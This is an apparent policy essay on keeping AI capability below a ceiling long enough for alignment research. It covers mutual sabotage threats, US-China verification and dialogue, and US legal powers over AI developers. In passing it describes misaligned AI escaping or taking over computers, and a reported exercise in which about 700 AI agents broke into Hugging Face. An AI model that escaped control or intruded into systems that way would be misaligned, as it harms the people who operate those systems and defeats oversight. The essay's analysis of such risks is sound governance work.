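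Knowing exactly what a developer's AI agents are doing today wouldn't be enough to reassure a rival. The developer could move them from alignment to capabilities research with new instructions, which takes much less time than building a data center. An AI that matches the best human alignment researchers can probably do much of the work of capabilities researchers too. A rival could therefore correctly believe that the agents are working on alignment and still think they are a few months from a breakout.

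This limits how far developers can safely raise alignment's share. In the case with 40 units of labor a month, raising the share from 10% to 30% triples automated alignment research, but it also triples the work that a rival could mistake for a recursion if it can't check what the agents are doing.

Security work creates a similar conflict. Carlsmith wants AI to help improve cybersecurity, partly to make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape or take over other computers. He also notes that better cybersecurity could have bad strategic effects, because the milder forms of mutual sabotage depend on cyberattacks. If a laboratory tightens security to contain its AI, it may also keep out foreign saboteurs, and their government could take this as preparation for exceeding the ceiling.

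Developers could try to make alignment work easier for rivals to recognize. They could promise to study only a fixed set of models and not train new ones, but that would rule out much alignment research, which consists of trying out training methods. They could publish more, but that would reveal how capable their models are. They could also let foreign scientists watch the work, though the visitors might learn techniques that their own country could use to catch up. A rival would still need a way to know that it was seeing all the work and not a selected part.

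### What people could do with the extra time

The formula counts only AI labor, but human researchers also gain from a longer window. In the unfavorable case, the 24-month window produces 48 units, 12 fewer than the baseline. People working without AI would make up the difference in the additional 12 months if they produced more than one sound unit a month, which is a fifth of the 5 units a month that AI produces in the baseline.

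Reviewers could also spend two and a half times as long on each unit of AI alignment work, because they would receive 4 units a month in the unfavorable case, compared with 10 in the baseline. If the extra time raised the sound fraction from 0.5 to 0.625, even the unfavorable case would yield 60 units. That improvement is large but not absurd if checking is the main bottleneck, and it would at least partly offset the harm from secrecy.

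Alignment researchers would benefit from working on the same models for longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Under a ceiling, researchers could repeat experiments, check each other's results and develop better tools for reading a particular model's internal workings.

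But if alignment researchers need frontier systems, as some supporters of racing argue, a ceiling on AI capabilities holds them back too, partly because findings about weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. Carlsmith notes that relying heavily on restraint stalls his safety feedback loop, because safety researchers can't use the more capable AI either. Each additional year of work on the same models would therefore probably help less. The second year could correct many errors from the first, but by the tenth, researchers might mostly be refining methods for systems that nobody plans to build again.

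A ceiling could make some existing safety research more useful. Much of it consists of forecasting what AI will be able to do, testing for dangerous abilities and checking whether models have hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that warnings from this research have little value if developers can't stop in response. Fear of sabotage would give them a reason to stop. However, the stopping point would depend on what frightened a rival government, and might be far from the point where tests showed danger.

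Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that laws, public debate and cultural change also take time, and that people can't speed them up at will, even with faster AI. They doubt that technical progress alone could keep AGI away from malicious users, or stop people from gradually handing power to AI because their competitors are doing it. Two more years would help with both problems, although the public can't debate projects that governments keep secret.

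Developers might feel less pressure to release a new model before they had finished testing it. If foreign competitors were also stuck below the ceiling, a three-month delay would set a developer back less than it would in an open race. The pressure would ease most for work close to the ceiling. Companies would still compete for customers with the models they were allowed to build, and domestic competitors could be as strong a reason to hurry as foreign ones.

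### How the ceiling ends

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence "for some years" rather than decades, until states can verify each other's conduct more reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues say humanity could later attempt an intelligence recursion with several states supervising. It would go slowly, partly because people would inspect the work as it proceeded.

Suppose AI could design six successive generations of models in one month each. The process would take six months without inspections, or 24 months if people spent three months inspecting each generation. During that time, alignment researchers would get help from increasingly capable models, which a fixed ceiling on capabilities would prevent. This is the most promising version of the argument that MAIM would help alignment, but most of the benefit comes from supervised recursion, not the threat of sabotage. The threat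 is useful if it remains effective long enough for states to agree on the supervision.

The ceiling could also break before they agree. A new government might be willing to risk an attack, or a state might discover that a rival had already crossed the line. By then, developers could have large stocks of chips and many ideas for better algorithms that they had been afraid to try at full scale. AI Impacts lists the argument that faster progress now might force slower progress later. A ceiling could have the opposite effect, slowing progress now and then allowing several years' progress within a few months once it broke.

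Suppose a ceiling near the bottom of the sweet spot holds for 12 months with 60 units of AI labor a month, and then breaks. Because of the stored-up progress, developers cross the rest of the sweet spot in three months instead of 12. If labor returns to 100 units a month, the total is

(12 × 60 + 3 × 100) × 0.10 × 0.5 = 51 units

The window lasts 15 months instead of 12 but produces less alignment work. Stored chips could increase the labor available in the last three months, but total labor would have to reach 160 units a month to match the baseline of 60 units of alignment work. People would then have to check 16 units of alignment work a month in the middle of a renewed race. Alignment's share of that labor would probably fall as well, since each government would assume its rivals had saved up just as much progress.

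By the time the ceiling broke, alignment researchers would have made progress of their own, including methods they had tested thoroughly on the models below it. Those methods might keep working if capability then rose in moderate steps. If the first new model were far more capable than the last, researchers might have no chance to test the methods on anything in between.

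## Negotiated limits and verification between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could limit AI development without either country threatening the other's data centers. The two governments would have to agree on a limit, verify each other's compliance, and decide how to respond to cheating. They could set the limit inside the sweet spot, whereas nobody chooses the limit under mutual assured AI malfunction. They could also leave the chips in place and reserve some of the computing power for alignment research.

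That last provision could matter most. In the favorable case for a ceiling held up by fear of sabotage, 24 months with 60 units of AI labor a month yielded 72 units of alignment work. If an agreement lasted as long and left developers the same labor, but made them give 30% of it to alignment, the total would be

24 × 60 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 216 units

Inspectors would then have to tell alignment research from capability research, which is harder than counting chips.

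Most proposals start with a limit on the compute used to train a model, because governments often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold at which a training run should get extra scrutiny. A limit on training wouldn't stop a developer from using thousands of copies of a model it already had to do AI research. To prevent an intelligence recursion, an agreement would also have to cover how developers use their finished models.

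### How each side could check

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of owner and auditing a random sample. The chip supply chain suits this scheme because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas every item on the international control list for nuclear technology has at least six manufacturers. In 2026 only a one-sided version exists. The United States licenses chip sales to China, where Nvidia's H200 is the best chip buyers can get, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

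Export licenses don't cover the chips that China makes for itself, and smugglers evade the licensing rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that in November 2026 American authorities were investigating possible chip smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The US Commerce Department restricted such rentals on November 16.

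Satellites can find large data centers, and heat and power lines give some idea of how much electricity a site uses. Both governments can already do this without anyone's permission. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for basing a treaty on such monitoring, since it relied on each side's satellites and forbade interference with them. Satellites are best at detecting the very largest projects. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

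A run at the 10²⁶ threshold is much easier to hide. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. About 32,000 of these chips could finish the run in 90 days, using roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling. Ordinary data centers use that much power, and newer chips would need less.

Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips, look for tampering and check the owner's reports. No agreement gives American or Chinese inspectors such access in the other country. The nearest thing in 2026 is METR's review of Anthropic, which the company allowed voluntarily. Inspections would miss any site that a government hadn't declared and its rival hadn't found.

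The remaining method is to check what the chips are computing. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. If 1% of the chips a developer declares idle are secretly in use, an auditor who tests 300 of them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

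The auditor learns only whether a chip is in use. This protects the developer's secrets, but the auditor cannot distinguish a chip answering customers' questions from one doing AI research. To verify that alignment research was getting its 30% share, inspectors would need records of the work itself and probably the right to rerun samples of it. The United States and China have no such system, and even with one, inspectors would struggle to classify work that advances both alignment and capabilities.

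Inspections would also make a secret breakout harder. In the earlier example, if inspections cut detection time from four months to one and the response still took two, the limit would hold as long as a breakout took more than three months, rather than more than six.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In their accounts of the meeting, the United States stressed misuse of AI, including by China, and China stressed its objections to US chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent mainly political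 and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy was sensible, and the negotiation was about when and how to announce it. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a limit that required them to give something up.

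The governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When President Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's announcement didn't define the dialogue's scope, but its ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader one, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

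Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they came after about 18. On September 20 he and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a regular dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. The White House confirmed both after that week's summit in Washington and said the next meeting would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

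The American and Chinese accounts of the September agreement differ over what to call the technology and over the role of the United Nations. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Three days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman still called the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence and stressed the UN's central role, according to a report by the state news agency 新華社, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The difference over the UN has more practical consequences. China wants global rules based on broad consensus, while the United States has not endorsed a system centered on the UN.

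#### What the incident channel could do

The channel might prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted by AI Safety China, warns that people could misread a malfunctioning AI system this way. This risk had become a practical worry by September, because nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would want to know quickly whether the US government had sent them.

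A phone line isn't enough for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and find technical staff to run the channel. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for deadlines, consequences when a country fails to report, and agreement on what counts as a serious loss of control.

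None of this limits how capable AI may become. The channel could keep an accidental war from ending the alignment window, but a state that correctly saw its rival pulling ahead would have as much reason to act as before.

#### November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

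In Washington on November 20, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, which is far less than an agreement on restrictions.

The exchange promised in the September agreement was separate from the leaders' meeting. The two sides scheduled it for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The report was published before that date, so it does not cover the outcome. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests could help alignment researchers, and they would give the two governments a common way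 to describe a dangerous model if they ever wanted to prohibit one.

### Calls to slow down and Trump's refusal

In a 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for slower AI progress. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps toward the same goal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did, but a company can't slow a foreign rival by itself.

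Alexandr Wang, who helped propose mutual assured AI malfunction and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning essay on November 22. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

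Trump had already said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), though he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies a few days later. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, the same week he announced the joint guardrails. His remarks are compatible with the guardrails if those cover only accidents and military use, but they are hard to reconcile with a ceiling on capability.

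He gave his reason in May, when he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent holds that companies are responsible for their own systems and can slow down whenever they like. But supporters of a slower pace want an agreement because a company that slows down alone gives up customers and perhaps its lead.

### If one side cheats

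A treaty would still face the commitment problem, and distrust is strong among people whose approval it might need. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to theft of American technology.

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by proposing a dialogue without bargaining or binding promises. Experts would share methods for testing, aligning and containing models, and each country would adopt whatever it found useful. This could make alignment research more productive on both sides, and there would be no commitments to cheat on. But it can produce only the restraint that each government would choose anyway. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further and wants some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

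Binding limits might survive through simple reciprocity, where each side keeps to the deal as long as the other does. Take the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma and treat them as monthly amounts: 3 each while both hold back, 4 for a state that races alone, and 2 each when both race. Keeping the agreement for a year is worth 36. A state that races secretly for d months, until its rival finds out and races too, gets

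4d + 2(12 − d) = 24 + 2d

Cheating benefits a country only if it goes undetected for more than six months. Good inspections could therefore provide much of the enforcement, unless a head start of a few months gave a decisive strategic advantage.

Belfield proposes that an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency check each country's rules, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import advanced chips. This would give governments a reason to join and a penalty for leaving. The incentive is weaker for China, which Bessent said was buying few H200s as it built its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was "probably many years behind". Washington also isn't offering China this access. Trump said on November 20 that he would sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, and both McGuire and the Brookings paper favor keeping export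 controls out of the safety talks.

The agency would also have trouble finding members on both sides. Belfield hoped it would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes that doesn't include China. In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

The harshest proposal is to enforce an agreement with military force. In TIME in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that hadn't signed. The MIRI essay notes that this approach assumes governments can detect dangerous progress and that destroying the data center would stop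 it.

An agreement would remove one weakness of mutual assured AI malfunction, because inspections would be in place before anyone had to decide whether to attack. Expelling the inspectors could be the trigger for an attack, and would be much easier to recognize than a gradual move toward full automation. The threat of attack would be most believable against a country without nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war would discourage an open attack on the United States or China with or without a treaty. The MIRI essay suggests combining threats with a share in the benefits of AI, so that both powers would lose something by leaving the agreement.

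## Legal powers over AI companies in the United States

The US government can limit or redirect domestic AI research without sabotage or a treaty, but it needs legal authority. Congress has never passed a law for taking control of an AI company, so officials would have to rely on older powers over factories, contracts, exports and secrets. These powers apply more easily to computing resources than to a model's design, and they give the government little control over researchers.

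### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the president the most direct power over private companies. A president can use it without a war or a declared emergency, as long as the action is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has broadened the definition of national defense over the years to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains.

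Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president issue priority orders, which require a company to serve the government before its other customers. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is able to fulfill, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. An allocation order could reserve part of a data center for the military. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that obeys has a defense if the customers it displaced sue.

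The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government use loans, purchases, grants and other financing to support production of goods that industry wouldn't otherwise supply in time. In October 2026, some of this money went to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The government could fund chip factories or data centers in the same way and attach conditions, but Congress controls the money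 and companies can decline it.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on training runs, safety tests and their protection of model weights, but President Trump later revoked the order. Officials can use such demands to learn what a developer is doing, but not to stop a training run.

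The same title protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under agreements the president has approved for national defense. Trump used this protection to help munitions makers work together, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers could try to coordinate a slowdown in research under a similar agreement if a president approved one.

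Most of the Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a temporary funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Another extension is likely but not certain. Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The annual defense bill, which carried an earlier extension, was still unresolved on November 17, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The antitrust protection, the defense against customers' lawsuits and foreign investment review have no expiry date.

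### Existing products and new ones

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which wouldn't allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the Pentagon could do so depends on what it ordered. The government has well-established authority to require a company to prioritize government orders for a model it already sells. Its authority to demand a product the company doesn't make is much less clear.

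Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can make a company accept orders for things it doesn't supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant it. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are skeptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. The Commerce Department's own regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

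An order to provide Claude without Anthropic's usage terms would fall between these cases. The government could argue that the model and its weights stay the same and only the contract changes. It could also cite its power to allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this dispute.

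An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Even if that argument succeeded, the government would have to specify what it wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier developer, points out that nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence relates to its alignment, so officials couldn't properly specify a model that was equally intelligent but never refused.

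Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts carry out their existing powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress hadn't granted that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion.

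By the same reasoning, a president who wanted more alignment research could probably do more by allocating chips than by directing the research itself. An order to reserve computing power for safety work would resemble earlier allocations, if the president could justify it as national defense. An order to develop a particular alignment method would face the same objection as an order to retrain a model.

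The government may not need to win any of these arguments because, as Rozenshtein notes, a credible threat can change a company's behavior while the law remains uncertain.

### Supply chain risk designations

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a company's products from the agency's systems and from the work contractors do for the agency. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes that define risk differently.

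One of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On August 27, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms didn't qualify, and she set aside the designation made under that statute. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

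The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the court ruled that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. The defense secretary also had to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the majority accepted both findings.

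Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic was still contesting the decision in mid-November.

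A company designated a supply chain risk keeps its weights, chips, staff and private customers. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning is worrying for alignment research, because training a model to refuse harmful tasks can now count as creating such a risk. A developer that depends on federal contracts would have a financial reason to train fewer limits into its models.

### Exports, emergencies and foreign investors

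Export controls apply when the Commerce Department decides that sending a technology abroad would threaten national security or foreign policy. They can cover chips, software, model weights and technical knowledge. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export, so a developer might need a license before one of its own researchers could work on a project. A rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

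Export controls generally don't cover published information, including model weights that anyone can download. Nor can the government use them to make a company work for it. But they are hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary judicial review.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. The threat has to come wholly or largely from abroad. A president could use this law to keep Chinese companies from renting American computing power, but not to take chips from a purely American developer. The Act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Courts haven't settled whether the exemption covers model weights.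 In early 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act didn't authorize Trump's emergency tariffs, which makes an aggressive new reading of it legally riskier.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign investor's purchase of an American company, or of a smaller stake that comes with access or influence. The committee can approve a deal on conditions, such as keeping the investor away from technical information, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2025, the government used Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel to obtain a "golden share", which lets it veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions. An AI developer that raised money in the Gulf might have to accept similar terms, but the committee has no authority over a developer with only American investors.

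### Secrecy and security clearances

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order that an invention be kept secret if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can seek compensation. The Act mainly affects inventions in patent applications. AI developers keep most of their methods secret instead of patenting them, so they can largely avoid it.

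The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce, so officials can't classify a private developer's research just because it has become dangerous. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even when a private person works it out independently. Other research usually becomes classified through a government contract. If a developer did its most advanced work for the Pentagon, officials could restrict who saw the results and exclude outside experts who might check them for errors.

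If the work were classified, officials would also influence who did it, because everyone with access would need a security clearance, which a foreign researcher might be unable to get. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should generally defer to the executive branch's judgment. But officials can't use the clearance system to bar somebody from unclassified AI research at a private company.

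None of these powers can keep researchers in their jobs. A Defense Production Act order binds the company, but its employees can resign. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, and Congress would have to restore the military draft before the government could conscript anyone.

### Equity stakes and eminent domain

The government can also gain influence by buying shares or taking them in return for support. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants into stock. It agreed not to take a board seat and to vote with the board on most matters, so even a large stake doesn't necessarily bring control. Officials could ask an AI developer for more, such as a veto over moving its headquarters or releasing its model weights. They would need the company's consent and money that Congress had made available for that purpose.

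Eminent domain allows the government to take property without the owner's consent, as long as the taking is for public use and the owner receives just compensation. Federal officials need a statute that authorizes the taking. They already have broad authority to take land, and can often get possession of a site soon after filing in court and depositing the estimated price. They could use this authority to take a data center building. Chips and model weights are harder to take, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's general power to requisition property expire in 1953.

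Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. But it covers "articles or materials", which fits physical goods such as tanks better than computing services. Full nationalization of an AI company would almost certainly require a new act of Congress. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property involved in designing one would be hard to resolve quickly.

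### What the Constitution prevents

The main limit on seizing a company by presidential order comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills because he feared a strike would interrupt supplies for the Korean War. Congress had given him other ways to deal with the strike but had rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to take the mills, even in wartime.

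Courts often judge presidential power using the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. If Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain. An allocation order that falls within the Defense Production Act would put the president in the strongest position. A seizure of model weights would be closer to the weakest, since Congress once granted a general requisition power and then let it lapse.

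The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Model weights could qualify as private property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The clause usually doesn't prevent a taking. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court explained that judges generally shouldn't stop a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

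Two wartime cases help show when a government order becomes a taking. During the First World War, officials requisitioned electricity at Niagara Falls and cut off water that a paper mill had a right to use. The mill's owner won compensation. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free up equipment and workers. The mines' owners received nothing in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government hadn't taken the mines for its own use. An order to hand over computing power resembles the Niagara case, while an order to stop training a model is closer to the mine closures.

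#### Is model design protected speech?

The First Amendment generally prevents the government from compelling people to express views they reject. Developers can argue that they make editorial choices when they decide what a model will say and refuse to do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected too, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices questioned how far the principle goes. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

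The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its policy views. The Anthropic rulings don't settle whether the government can force a company to change its product, because they concerned a refusal to buy one.

The speech argument is probably strongest against an order to retrain a model that people will talk to, and weaker if the model only guides a drone. Even if judges accepted that training is speech, the government could argue that national security justified the order. It would then have to explain why it couldn't buy a suitable model from someone else.

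### An order to reserve 40% of a developer's computing power

Suppose a crisis begins while the Defense Production Act is in force, and the president orders a developer to reserve 40% of its computing power for defense for six months. The defense secretary would determine that the military program was necessary, and the Commerce Department would issue an allocation order. The department's regulations already provide for a "set-aside", which requires a company to reserve capacity for future government orders.

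Because disobeying the order is a crime, the developer would probably comply under protest and ask a federal court to suspend it. The developer could argue that the president had failed to make the findings needed to control a civilian market. That argument is doubtful because the requirement concerns the general distribution of a material, while this order covers one company's services.

The developer might do better by arguing that it sells access to its models and has never rented out bare chips. This argument would help little if the military wanted to run Claude or another existing model, but if the military wanted the chips to train its own model, the developer could say that the order demanded a new service. A free-speech claim would be weak in either case, unless the government also told the developer how its models should behave. If the developer rented its chips from a cloud company,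 the government might need a second order directed at that company.

For compensation, assume that the developer's entire computing capacity would rent for $1 billion a month. The reserved part is worth

0.40 × $1 billion × 6 = $2.4 billion

If the military used three-quarters of this capacity and paid the market rate, the developer would receive $1.8 billion. The order would have left the other $600 million of capacity idle. The developer could sue for that amount as a taking in the Court of Federal Claims, but the case could take years. The developer probably couldn't recover the value of a lost lead in AI research, because courts usually award the market value of what the government took and exclude wider business losses.

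Displaced customers would probably get no compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a favorable price, but the government requisitioned the mill's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the company nothing.

A judge could rule on a temporary restraining order within days, but would be reluctant to grant one during a military crisis when the developer could seek compensation later. A fuller hearing and an appeal could take weeks or months. In the steel case, a district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after it. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to rule on Anthropic's designation. At that pace, the 40% order would expire before the appeal ended, and half of a 12-month alignment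 window would be over.

The result could change if the president issued the order after the DPA had lapsed. Without another statute supporting the order, the president would be in much the same position as Truman, and the developer would have a good chance of stopping the order. The result would be harder to predict if the DPA lapsed halfway through the six months. The Act preserves contracts made before it expires, but it's less clear whether a developer would still have to reserve capacity that the government hadn't yet bought.

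## What the United States government has done so far, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, the US government mostly asked AI developers for information and promises. It has not seized an AI company or reserved part of one's computing power for defense, but it went beyond requests twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from defense work, and the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models. One measure of how binding each step was is what a company would have lost by refusing.

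### Reporting rules and a proposed Manhattan Project

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. Breaking those promises would not have been a crime, but an executive order Biden issued that October legally required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, so officials would know who could carry out such a training run. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and hadn't finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

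In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-style race to AGI. The commission advises Congress and has no power to carry out its recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund the effort through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defense orders. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project and the government owned its main plants, whereas this plan would have paid existing companies to do much of the work.

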